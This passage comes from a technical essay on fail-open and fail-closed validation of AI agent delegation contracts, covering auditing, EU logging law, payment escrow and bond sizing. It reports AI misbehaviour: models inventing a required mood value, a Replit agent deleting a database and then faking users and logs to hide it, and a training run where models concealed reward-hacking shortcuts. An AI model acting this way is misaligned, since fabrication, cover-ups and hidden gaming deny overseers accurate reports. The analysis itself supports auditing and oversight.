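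GPT-5.5 invented a public reaction in 2% of trials when it could answer in prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a form with a required field for the public's mood. Nine of the other models also invented one every time they filled in the form. Usman told six models not to guess, which made no difference for four of them.

The form caused these inventions, not the failure policy. An invented mood satisfies the validator, so it would pass under either policy with no violation recorded. Fail-closed may still add to the pressure to invent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. A strict validator would reject that honest answer as badly formatted, and a retry that demanded the missing field might push the model to make up a value. Usman did not test retries, so we can't tell from this study how often that would happen.

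A developer can make "insufficient evidence" a valid answer. GPT-5.5 used that option every time it was available, but the nine open models still invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials. Free-text fields can also help. When GPT-5.5 filled in a form about an untranscribed customer call, it invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation, because it could write in the quotation field that none was available. A developer can test for invented answers by asking the delegate a few unanswerable questions.

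Even when a question has an answer, a correctly formatted result may contain the wrong one. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that models whose output matched the required format more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. Retries that raise the share of results passing a format check do not necessarily make the results more accurate.

### When a broken check stops everything

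Fail-closed checks can also turn a small fault into a large outage. If every request has to pass a check and the check breaks, every request fails, and retrying doesn't help. Two outages in 2025 show how this can happen, though both involved configuration data rather than the results of AI agents.

According to Cloudflare's report, its outage of 18 November 2025 began when a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system. The software that carries customers' web traffic allowed at most 200 entries in the file, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Websites across the network returned errors, and it took about three hours to get most traffic flowing again. The limit was a reasonable safeguard against using too much memory, but the software should have kept using the previous file instead of stopping all traffic.

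Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 had a similar cause. According to Google's incident report, a policy record with blank fields spread around the world within seconds. The program that checks incoming requests against such policies couldn't handle the blanks and crashed. Google promised to redesign the program so that it would fail open and let requests through if a check broke down. Recovery was slow in one large region because the restarting programs all contacted the same database at once. Delegators that all retry a rejected task at the same moment could overload a delegate in the same way, so each should wait a random interval first.

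Failing open can also cause harm. Some of Cloudflare's customers were on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every visitor the score of a likely bot, so those who blocked bots turned away real people.

These outages are a good argument for a separate policy on checks that break down, such as the one in Kubernetes, but a weaker argument against rejecting a result that a working check has found in violation. However, a broken check can look like a working one. For example, if an LDP delegator's clock jumped ahead by a day, every result with a deadline that day would count as late, and a fail-closed policy would reject them all.

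A sudden change in the rejection rate is a useful warning. If a validator that normally rejects 10% of results starts rejecting all of them, the fault is more likely to be in the validator than in every delegate at once. The delegator's program can then stop retrying, keep the rejected outputs and alert a person, which costs less than paying for the same work repeatedly.

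## What does each policy leave for an auditor?

Saved outputs are also useful weeks later, when an auditor has to work out how a wrong figure got into a report. The auditor may be an outsider or someone who built the system. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define auditing as reconstructing what a system did from trustworthy evidence. They argue that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless its design makes auditing possible.

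An auditor has five main questions about a result that broke its contract. The table shows how far the auditor can answer them from LDP's records, assuming the delegator saved the error or the result.

| Question | After a rejection | After an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Which condition broke? | In the error message and the violation code | In the violation code, unless the delegator streamed the task |
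| At which step? | The delegate's ID, but not its place in the pipeline | The same |
| What was the output? | Attached to the error | The result itself |
| Who accepted it? | Nobody, unless someone overrode the rejection | No name, only a policy set in advance |
| What happened to it next? | No record | No record |

The violation code for the summary shows that it exceeded its token budget. The auditor needs the contract to learn that the limit was 6,000 tokens, but LDP's adapter keeps the contract only in memory. Prakash also provides fields for the chain of delegates that handled a result, and for whether the delegate, another agent, a tool or a person verified it. These fields help an auditor trace a result's origin, but they don't record where it went afterward.

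Under fail-open, the person who chose the policy, perhaps months earlier, is the one who accepted the summary. Prakash's sample contract has no field for that person's name.

### A minimal record

One format can serve both policies, with an entry for every decision. For the 8,200-token summary, it might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task, step and attempt | Quarterly summary, step 2, first attempt |
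| Contract | A saved copy, with the name of its owner |
| Violation | Tokens: limit 6,000, measured 8,200, figure reported by the delegate |
| Checks that did not run | Cost: no figure supplied |
| Output | A saved copy and its hash |
| Decision | Rejected or accepted, when, and by which policy or person |
| What followed | After a rejection, the retry, repair or override; after an acceptance, every step that used the summary |

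The row for checks that did not run prevents the common mistake of treating them as passed. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) gives each suspected violation one of three verdicts. A violation is supported if every run that could have produced the records broke the rule, ruled out if no such run did, and "unknown" otherwise. By this standard, if an LDP result has no token count, its compliance with the budget is unknown.

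Han also proves that removing records can turn a firm verdict into "unknown" but never into its opposite, as long as a missing record never counts as proof that nothing happened.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a strict way to keep such a log. A single coordinating program writes exactly one entry for each decision and never deletes any. When it rejects another agent's proposal, it records the rule the proposal would have broken. When it accepts one, it records the new state of the system and a proof that every rule still holds. This design has no equivalent of fail-open, but a delegator could use the same log with a third kind of entry for accepted violations.

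A validator can check the log too. In *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), researchers made seven copies of a valid record, each with one deliberate fault, such as a missing run ID in the audit data. The checks flagged all seven. The researchers matched each fault to a check designed to find it, so the result shows only that the checks work as intended.

### What each policy reveals about its mistakes

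Under a fail-open policy, an auditor can follow a result that broke its contract and see what it caused. A fail-closed policy prevents any harm the result would have done, but the auditor can't tell whether it would have done any. Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid the loan.

In the earlier example of 1,000 results, the validator flagged 160, including 40 that met every condition. Under fail-closed, the log contains 160 rejections that all look alike. If the delegator kept the outputs, a person could review 40 of them at random and would expect to find about 10 wrong rejections. The estimated total would then be about 40, give or take 19. That is precise enough to show that the validator needs improvement, but not to compare it with a slightly better one.

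The reviewer should record whether the result really violated the condition and, separately, whether the output was fit for use. A good summary that exceeded its token limit by using 8,200 tokens would get a yes on both. The validator made no mistake, but the delegator still lost a usable result.

An auditor who reviews only rejections will not find the 80 violations that the validator missed, because under either policy they are among the 840 results without a flag. A random sample of 100 unflagged results would contain nine or ten of these violations on average.

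Outcomes under fail-open can mislead as well, because a run may end well despite a serious fault. In one of Han's tests, agents had to choose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports supported BETA, while two copies of the same news story supported DELTA. The rules required the copies to be counted once, but the step that admitted evidence counted both, which put DELTA ahead by six points to four. The system still answered BETA because a later agent noticed the duplication and corrected for it.

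Han's system still answered correctly in 43 of 72 cases where the rules for admitting evidence were deliberately violated. An auditor who investigated only wrong answers would have missed those 43 violations. A language model that looked for several kinds of broken mechanisms identified 26% of them from the system's public outputs and 63% from its internal records.

Han isolated the effect of a violation by replaying each run up to the step in question and then continuing it in three ways: unchanged, with the rule broken, and with the rule restored. A delegator could test its rejections similarly by continuing some runs with the rejected output and comparing the results.

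*RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) uses replays to count both the regressions a rule prevented and the repairs it blocked. It accepts a replay only if the saved outputs cover everything the alternative path needs. A replay that accepts a rejected summary rarely meets this condition, because the later agents never read the summary and so have no saved replies to it. The delegator would have to run those agents again, with emails and payments switched off.

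### When somebody overrides a rejection

Suppose an editor reads the rejected summary, likes it and pastes it into the board report. The log still ends with CONTRACT_VIOLATED, so an auditor would reasonably conclude that nobody used the text. Prakash lists overriding the policy as one of the delegator's options but doesn't describe any record of the override. The "human_verified" status could show that a person checked the summary, but not that they waived its budget.

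*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording approvals and waivers alongside technical events, including who was responsible and any limits on scope. An override of a rejection is one such waiver, so its record should identify the rejection, the person who overrode it, the reason, the waived condition and the permitted use. The original rejection should stay in the log because it was the correct outcome under the policy at the time.

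The override should also apply to only one version of the text. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) ties each approval to the exact versions of the context, rule, component, input and output that the reviewer saw. If someone later adds a paragraph of projections to the summary, the old approval does not cover the revised summary.

The same applies to a repaired result. According to *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), recovery is not evidence of completion.

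### Finding the first broken step

An LDP contract covers one task, so its record cannot show where trouble began in a longer pipeline. In March 2026, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, proposed a record of the whole run, called a Message-Action Trace. Every message, tool call, memory update or handoff adds an entry with these parts:

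- the step number, the acting agent and its role
- a filtered summary of the system's state
- the action and what came back
- links between claims and their evidence
- the contracts that apply to the step, and the verdict

The verdict records whether the step passed, which contracts it broke, how severe the violation was, and the response, such as a retry or a block.

A step contract tests a single entry, for example whether the agent called only services on its permitted list. A trace contract tests the run so far, so it can cover order and progress. One trace contract requires a verification within the last *h* steps before any action that affects an outside system. Another would catch an agent stuck in a loop. It adds up the unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and requires the total to fall at least once in every window of *w* steps until the run ends.

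The first violating step is the earliest entry that breaks a contract, which may come later than the original mistake. In the manufacturer example, the trace would show the misread forecast as the first violation only if a contract compared the number with its source or with earlier forecasts. Otherwise the first violation might be an exceeded spending limit at the procurement step, and the auditor would start with an agent that had done its job correctly.

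Even so, verdicts at each step should save the auditor a lot of guesswork. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested methods for diagnosing failed runs after the fact. In one setting, these methods identified the responsible agent in 52% to 69% of cases and the decisive step in only 23% to 38%.

The framework saves the random seed, tool outputs, retrieved documents and any faults the testers introduced, so an engineer can replay a failure, fix it and run the same case again. Replaying a live model is less reliable. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) warns that model outputs vary between runs and that vendors update hosted models without notice, so the record must include the model's version and settings. The survey suggests that auditors replay a sample of decisions, report how often the results match and explain any differences.

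Paduraru and colleagues store identifiers, hashes and redacted data to limit sensitive text in the trace. A hash can confirm that a saved summary is the one the delegate returned, but nobody can recover the summary from it. A delegator that wants to review rejections therefore has to keep the full outputs elsewhere, with restricted access.

Their rule for faults in outside services also requires more than a log entry. The system must detect a fault within a set number of steps, respond within another set number, and still produce a final answer that satisfies its contracts. By that standard, a fail-open record would count as detecting the fault but not responding to it.

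The paper reports no experimental results, so it doesn't show how well the framework finds faults in practice. It defines measures for a later study, such as the share of runs that break a trace contract.

### Why a claim of completion is weak evidence

A complete trace can still contain false statements. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, August 2026) collects 31 core cases in which an AI system wrongly claimed success or correctness, plus one disputed case. Each core case had to be a real, dated, public incident with two independent sources, and known facts had to contradict the system's claim.

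In one case, a lawyer filed a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In another, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. Of the 32 cases, 13 involved invented information, eight broken work, five harmful side effects, four unfinished work and two gaming of the success measure.

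For each case, Ng and colleagues identified the minimum evidence that a system should have required before accepting the claim:

| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| A lookup of the cited source | 8 |
| Captured logs | 8 |
| A test run | 7 |
| A person's approval | 5 |
| The state of an outside system | 3 |
| A screenshot | 1 |

The collection contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents make false claims. Ng and colleagues also judged in hindsight which evidence would have exposed each failure. They acknowledge that where an agent had already done damage, only an earlier barrier, such as a permission check, could have prevented it.

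Hard evidence is evidence that a program can verify without trusting the model, while soft evidence depends on the model's own account. A fresh run of the test suite is hard evidence that a software patch works, but the agent's statement that the tests passed is soft. LDP's token and cost checks rely on figures from the delegate, so only its deadline check uses hard evidence.

Ng and colleagues also recommend chaining log entries so that each entry's hash depends on the one before. Changing an old entry then invalidates the hashes that follow. This protects the log from later tampering, but it doesn't correct a false token count supplied by the delegate.

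Many agent systems collect suitable evidence without requiring it. Of 12 systems that Ng and colleagues examined, 11 captured tool outputs and nine captured file changes, but only two had a documented gate that checked evidence before accepting the work. These were GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which relies on the developer's automated tests, and OSWorld, a benchmark. The comparison used public documentation, so it may have missed undisclosed gates.

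Hard evidence can also be incomplete. Ng and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8% of AI-written patches that had looked correct on a coding benchmark failed when researchers ran more of the developers' own tests.

### Does anybody read the violations?

A fail-open policy relies on somebody reading at least a sample of the records. No study appears to have measured how often people review contract violations by AI agents. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of computer operations, and much of it comes from companies that sell monitoring tools.

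IBM cites a 2023 survey by the vendor Vectra of 2,000 security analysts, whose teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Carrier Management (2026) reported on a newer survey by NeuBird AI of 1,039 people in IT operations. The survey found that customers discovered outages before monitoring tools did, that alert fatigue was the top operational challenge, and that 70% of alerts required no action.

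These figures are for alerts, which are meant to interrupt someone. People probably read violation records inside completed results even less often, because the records don't interrupt anyone.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes a sales and marketing agent at Port of Context that kept failing partway through its runs. The agent was reading so much raw text that it hit a usage limit after using most of its budget. From outside, this looked like an unreliable tool or a temporary problem with the model, and nobody found the cause until someone counted the tokens.

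Suppose a delegator accepts 10,000 results a day and 2% have a recorded violation. At three minutes each, reviewing all 200 would take ten hours. Reviewing a random sample of 20 takes one hour and, over a month, shows the common problems fairly well. The sample would probably miss a rare but serious violation, so every violation of a condition such as "no personal data" needs an alert.

A delegator can set alert thresholds for routine violations instead of alerting someone to each one. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommends basing alerts on summary figures and keeping detailed traces for debugging. It suggests starting with cost, because a sudden rise usually means a bug. A delegator could likewise alert someone when the share of over-budget results doubles. CNCF also advises removing passwords and personal data from audit logs, since many people may search them after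 an incident.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations. Within the operator's organisation, each contract should also have a named owner who receives its alerts, responds to them and can change its limits. Otherwise the same violation may recur for months while everyone assumes someone else is dealing with it.

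### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will make keeping logs a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. A pipeline that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that summarises quarterly reports probably would not. The main duties appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

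| Article | Who or what it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system | It must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Providers, who develop the system or market it under their name | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system | Monitor it, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents |

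Other EU or national law can change the six-month minimum, and a system's purpose may call for a longer period.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, systems in use before the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

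None of the three articles mentions delegation contracts or failure policies, and recording a fault does not by itself permit anyone to use the faulty result. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk as the Act defines it, Article 26 requires the deployer to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and to suspend use. For providers, Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists corrective action as a separate duty from keeping logs. An ignored violation record could even count against an organisation by showing that the organisation had information about the problem. A token overrun would rarely be serious enough to matter here, but a safety violation might be.

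Article 12 does not specify how detailed the logs must be for most systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures arise in delegation, oversight and repair. If regulators adopt that reading, organisations may have to log overrides as well as the rejections they reverse.

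## How does the policy affect trust and payment between agents?

Violation records can also influence which delegates get more work and how much they are paid, so both sides have a reason to manipulate the records. The problem is worst when different companies run the two agents, because the company selling the delegate's services earns money when the delegate's results are accepted, and it usually controls the software that reports the token count. Within a single company's pipeline, a language model isn't paid when its summary is accepted.

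### What a delegate gains by misreporting

If such a company charges by the token, under fail-open it earns more from a summary that used 8,200 tokens than from one that used 6,000. The violation record costs the company nothing unless the delegator later uses it to choose delegates or reduce payment.

Under fail-closed, if the delegator does not pay for rejected work, the company earns nothing if it honestly reports using 8,200 tokens, but almost the full budget if it falsely reports 5,990. Omitting the count might also work, because LDP's adapter skips the budget check without one. Only delegates that admit going over budget then lose payment.

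A delegator that uses its fail-open log to rank delegates creates a similar incentive. The company may decide that a clean record is worth more than payment for the extra tokens.

Prakash suggests three remedies: enforcing limits while the task runs, cryptographic receipts for the resources used, and a link to the platform's billing. With each, the delegator would rely less on the delegate's own figures. A fixed price is simpler, because the delegate pays for its own overrun. But it lets the delegate earn more by skimming the quarterly report or using a cheaper model, shortcuts that are harder for a validator to detect than a large token count.

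Google observed a similar effect while training a model. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the intended task, and in one small run the training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

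Unlike training, rejecting a result in a pipeline does not change the delegate's model. Rejections could still encourage misreporting if a developer trained the delegate on which results delegators accepted, or if delegators kept hiring whichever delegates reported the lowest figures. Software usually counts the tokens, so a false count is more likely to come from the company's code than from the model. Google's run shows that penalising disclosure can reduce disclosure without reducing the behaviour, but we can't infer from it how often delegates would misreport.

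### What a delegator gains by rejecting

A fail-closed policy can give the delegator an incentive to find violations. LDP attaches the whole summary to the error and has no rules about payment. If the parties have agreed that rejected work is free, the delegator gets the summary without paying whenever it can point to a violation.

A delegator could also cause a violation deliberately by setting a token budget that it knows is too small. Or it could wait until after the deadline to collect a result that was ready on time, because LDP's adapter checks the deadline against the delegator's clock when the result is collected. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework proposed by Google DeepMind, describes another motive. A delegator might report false failures to damage a competitor's reputation and drive it out of the market.

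Human workers have faced this problem for years on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" post small paid tasks. Requesters review the finished work and pay only for what they approve, as Silberman and Irani (2016) explain in *Operating an Employer Reputation System*. A requester who doesn't want to pay has to reject the work, according to CloudResearch's *Can I Decline a Worker's Submission Without Rejecting Their Work?*, a help page for researchers who use the site. Rejections also damage the worker's reputation, and a worker with many of them qualifies for fewer tasks and may lose the account.

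In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 437 workers' comments on Amazon Mechanical Turk's terms and identified rejection as a major risk. They traced unfair rejections to badly designed tasks, unclear instructions, technical errors and malicious requesters. The first three could easily occur between AI agents without any dishonesty. For example, a deadline with the wrong time zone would cause repeated unfair rejections.

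Some requesters do exploit the rule. According to *Mass rejections are still very real*, by the advocacy group Turkopticon, almost half of the workers who wrote a Bill of Rights for the site demanded protection from employers who take work without paying. Turkopticon lets workers report and avoid such employers. These sources show that workers consider unpaid use a serious problem, but not what share of rejected work requesters went on to use.

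Workers also adapt to automatic checks. Some tasks set a minimum response time to ensure careful work, but workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reported that they often did something else until the time was up.

An AI delegate could protect itself by sending only an excerpt until the delegator pays, but then the delegator couldn't inspect the whole result before paying. Alternatively, the delegator could be required to pay if it overrides a rejection. A delegator that rejected the summary and later decided to use it would pay for the agreed 6,000 tokens, and the delegate would receive nothing for the other 2,200. This works only if the delegator admits to using the text, since the delegate can't detect whether it was copied from an error message.

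### Choosing delegates by claimed or observed quality

Delegates can misreport their quality as well as their token use. Prakash simulated a program that chose among ten delegates, each with a true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02, while the other three exaggerated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to put them at the top. The program used three methods to choose a delegate for each of 100 tasks.

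| How the program chose | Average quality of the results | Tasks sent to exaggerating delegates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| By the delegates' own scores | 0.55 | 100% |
| By "attested" scores | 0.95 | 0% |

Choosing delegates by the scores they gave themselves was worse than choosing at random, because the program always picked one that exaggerated. Prakash calls this the provenance paradox.

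The simulation used the exact true qualities as the "attested" scores. The 0.95 is therefore the result for a perfect evaluator, and any real one would make mistakes. Prakash has not built a system for attesting quality and lists this as future work.

The paradox also depends on how many delegates exaggerate and by how much. Prakash tried 36 combinations of pool size, share of dishonest delegates and degree of exaggeration. Choosing by the delegates' own scores did worse than choosing at random in ten of them, mostly where at least 30% of the delegates were dishonest and exaggerated considerably. In milder conditions, the scores could still be useful.

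A test with real models gives weaker support. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences but claimed the highest quality. Claude Sonnet graded the answers to ten reasoning tasks from 1 to 10. Choosing by claimed quality always selected the restricted Haiku and scored 8.90, while choosing at random scored 9.30.

But always choosing Sonnet, supposedly the best model, also scored just 9.30. If the random condition used all three models equally often and each performed as it did elsewhere, the ordinary Haiku would have averaged about 9.7, more than Sonnet. With so few tasks, chance could explain much of the difference. Sonnet also graded some of its own answers.

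The experiment did not involve contracts or failure policies, but records of contract violations could supply some of the missing information about quality. LDP labels each quality score by its source: the delegate's own claim, a trusted third party, an outside benchmark, or LDP's observation of recent calls. A delegator could calculate an observed score from the share of a delegate's results that met their contracts, giving recent results more weight.

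Such a score would have the same weaknesses as the checks. LDP compares only time, tokens and cost, so a delegate that returned poor summaries quickly and cheaply would have a perfect record. The score could also reward misreporting. Suppose one delegate exceeds its budget 10% of the time and reports it, while another exceeds its budget 30% of the time and hides it. Their recorded compliance rates would be 90% and 100%, so the delegator would prefer the dishonest one. This would recreate the paradox with data that look like observations. The delegator should base the score on what it can measure itself, and keep unverified results separate from successful ones.

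A short record also barely distinguishes a delegate that breaks 5% of its contracts from one that breaks 10%, since over 20 tasks they average one and two violations. If the delegator drops a delegate after an unlucky start, it stops collecting evidence that might correct the mistake. Sending a few low-risk tasks to delegates with poor records would help.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that a delegate can also build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. They also distinguish reputation, the public record of a delegate's reliability, from trust, a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task. A delegate with a good reputation for summaries might still fall short of the threshold for moving money.

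### When the delegate receives payment

A bad reputation hurts a delegate only through later work, so withholding payment until somebody has checked the result has a more direct effect. Sharma (2026) proposes rules for doing this in *PACT*, an Internet-Draft, which is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. Sharma wrote it as an individual, and the September version is experimental and expires in March 2027. Sharma knows of nobody who uses it to exchange messages yet.

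A *PACT* contract involves a facilitator and a verifier as well as the delegator and the delegate. The facilitator holds the money in escrow, so neither side can take it until the agreed conditions are met. The verifier, who must be independent of both sides, judges the result. The delegator pays the price into escrow, and the delegate adds a deposit, called a bond, which it can lose if its work fails. A separate fund pays for verification.

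The contract specifies when the facilitator releases the price:

| Release | When the delegate gets the money | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On verification (the default) | After the verifier passes the result | The delegate has to wait for the check |
| On window | After a set period without a successful challenge | Nobody may look for faults |
| Optimistic | On delivery, before any verdict | Only the bond can compensate the delegator for money already released |
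| Unsecured | On delivery, with no bond to match the amount released | The delegator is giving the delegate credit |

Release on verification is like a fail-closed policy for the money, while optimistic release is closer to fail-open. However, using a result and paying for it are separate decisions. A delegator in a hurry could use a summary immediately and still leave the payment in escrow until the verifier finishes.

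Several of Sharma's rules address problems that LDP does not. A delivery without the required evidence fails, whereas an LDP result without a token count passes. An independent verifier also makes it harder for a delegator to invent a violation. In the first version of *PACT*, a delegator could replace the acceptance test after signing, run the new test and report the failure. The delegate would then lose its bond, while the delegator kept the work. The current version includes a hash of the test in the contract, so a replacement would not match.

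Sharma also requires conditions that a delegate cannot satisfy by returning almost nothing. If a contract for converting a database requires only 99% of the returned rows to be correct, a delegate could return one correct row out of millions and pass. A condition on completeness prevents this.

A delegator can receive useful work for free if the violation is real. When a result fails, the facilitator returns any unreleased money to the delegator and uses the bond for compensation and penalties. None of this pays the delegate for the failed work, even if the delegator uses it.

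### How large a bond has to be

Sharma calculates how large the bond must be to make honest work at least as profitable as cheating. The calculation uses five quantities:

- *P* is the price
- *C* is what honest work costs the delegate
- *B* is the bond
- *E* is the amount released before the verdict
- *q* is the probability that somebody detects and proves the cheating before the contract's deadlines expire

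An honest delegate earns *P* − *C* and gets its bond back. Suppose a cheating delegate spends nothing and sends a worthless result. With probability 1 − *q* it gets away with this and earns *P*. With probability *q* it keeps only the early payment *E* and loses the bond. Honest work is at least as profitable if:

*P* − *C* ≥ (1 − *q*)*P* + *q*(*E* − *B*)

This simplifies to:

*q*(*P* − *E* + *B*) ≥ *C*

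The facilitator does not know *C*, but a sensible delegate would not accept a job that costs more than the price. Replacing *C* with *P* therefore covers the worst case, and solving for the bond gives Sharma's rule:

*B* ≥ *P*(1 − *q*)/*q* + *E*

In Sharma's example, the price is 180 USDC (a digital currency that tracks the US dollar) and the bond is 18 USDC, or 10% of the price. With no early payment, the rule requires *q* to be at least 180/198, or about 91%. The next table shows the smallest bond that satisfies the rule at other detection rates.

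| Chance of catching a cheat | Bond with no early payment | Bond with 18 paid early |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 18 |
| 90% | 20 | 38 |
| 60% | 120 | 138 |
| 50% | 180 | 198 |

Each unit paid early adds one unit to the required bond. If the facilitator released 18 on delivery, a bond of 18 would be enough only if detection were certain.

Sharma's conclusion that a 10% bond deters cheating only if the detection rate exceeds 91% is too strong, because it assumes that honest work costs the delegate the whole price. If the work costs 60, the earlier condition requires a detection rate of only 60/198, or about 30%. A facilitator that does not know the delegate's costs can still safely require 91%.

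*PACT* may also be too optimistic about verifiers that check every result. Sharma sets *q* to 1 in that case and requires no bond for deterrence, but a verifier can check every result and still miss violations. If a validator catches 60% of cheats, *q* is 0.6 even when it checks everything, and the rule requires a bond of 120. If it checked a random fifth of the results, *q* would fall to 0.12 and the required bond would rise to 1,320, over seven times the price.

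The formula also leaves out honest delegates whose work fails by mistake. If *f* is the chance of this, and nothing is paid early, the condition becomes:

(*q* − *f*)(*P* + *B*) ≥ *C*

With the 60% detection rate and a 5% false rejection rate, a bond of 18 would deter cheating if honest work cost less than about 109. Mistaken rejections would cost an honest delegate an average of 9.90 per contract, and a larger bond would increase that loss. Reliable delegates might raise their prices or refuse the work.

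The cost of checking limits what a delegator can do about *q*. Sharma estimates that repeating a large data conversion costs about as much as doing it the first time, while running a prepared acceptance test costs a small fraction of 1% of the price. At that cost, the verifier can check everything. When checking costs around 1% of the price, checking a sample is efficient, but the required bond approaches the price. Above roughly 10%, no bond a delegate would reasonably post makes it worthwhile for outsiders to look for faults.

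The same reasoning applies to false token counts. Suppose a delegate has overrun its budget on a five-cent summary and will get nothing if it admits this. If audits catch 10% of false reports, the penalty has to be at least 45 cents, or nine times the price, to make lying unprofitable. Few delegates would deposit that much for one summary. But if each order earns one cent of profit, losing the next 45 orders would be just as large a penalty. For small, repeated tasks, an accurate record of past violations can therefore replace a bond, provided that audits catch some of the lies.

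Escrow also adds overhead. Tomašev and colleagues expect that for short, routine tasks with little at stake, negotiating and verifying a contract could cost more than the task is worth, so agents should skip both steps. A five-cent summary is probably such a task.

Their own proposal for larger tasks is similar to *PACT*'s release after a window. The delegate posts a bond, and its work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period. A challenge requires the delegator to post a matching bond, which discourages false claims of failure but may also discourage honest ones. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error found after the period ends affects only the delegate's reputation. They also argue that contracts should protect the delegate as much as the delegator, for example with compensation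 for cancelled tasks. Their framework has not been tested in an experiment.

### Who answers for a faulty result in a chain

Payment becomes more complicated when a delegate hires another agent. Suppose agent A pays agent B 180 for a financial report, and B pays agent C 60 to extract the figures. C's result breaks its contract, but B accepts the result under a fail-open policy and uses it in the report, so A receives a report with a wrong revenue figure.

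Under Tomašev and colleagues' framework, B answers to A for the whole report and cannot excuse itself by blaming C. A has no contract with C, but B can try to recover its loss under its separate agreement with C. B must also send A signed evidence that it checked C's work, so A judges both B's own work and B's ability to supervise C.

That evidence is only as reliable as B's validator and records. If B uses LDP under a fail-open policy and collects C's result by streaming, the violation is never recorded, and B might tell A in good faith that the result was sound. A may not know that C took part, because LDP does not enforce a contract's limit on further delegation.

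Fail-open is therefore riskier for the agent in the middle than for one that uses the result itself. When B accepts C's faulty figures, it risks A rejecting the report, and B could then lose the 180 and its own bond. If B had rejected the figures before paying, it would have kept the 60 and could have hired another agent.

*PACT* follows the same principle. When a subcontractor fails, its bond compensates the agent that hired it, but that agent still owes its own client everything it promised. Otherwise, an agent could hand a large job to a subcontractor it secretly controls, let the subcontractor fail, and offer the client only the subcontractor's small bond.

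Sharma advises an agent in B's position to make sure its subcontractors' combined liability at least equals its own. In *PACT*'s example, B's liability is capped at 180 and its two subcontractors' liability at 60 each. If both subcontractors failed completely, B would have to cover the remaining 60.

The timing also puts B at a disadvantage. *PACT* requires every subcontract to be final before the challenge period for the main contract can end, so A can still challenge B's work after B has lost the right to challenge C's. This gap may be short, but B bears the cost of any fault in C's work that A discovers during it. B therefore has a good reason to check C's result as soon as it arrives and promptly challenge any violation.

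B could instead tell A about the violation before delivering the report. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar rule for long chains, called a liability firebreak. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for renewed authority. Under a fail-open policy with this rule, B would have to either accept C's faulty figures at its own risk or ask for permission to use them, and it could not pass them on without a warning.

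Asking a person shifts responsibility to them only if they can make a real decision. Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing people in a chain merely to absorb blame. A manager who receives 200 requests a day, each with only a violation code and an "approve" button, cannot judge whether C's revenue figure is right. The manager would need the figure, its source, the broken condition and enough time to compare them.

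## When is rejecting better than accepting?

Nobody can study every flagged result closely, so a delegator needs a rule for which ones to accept, inspect or reject. It can get one by comparing expected costs, using four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a flagged result is unfit for use
- *L* is the loss if somebody uses an unfit result
- *R* is the cost of rejecting the result and redoing the task
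- *i* is the cost of inspecting the output

The 8,200-token summary certainly broke its contract, but *p* is the chance that it is a bad summary.

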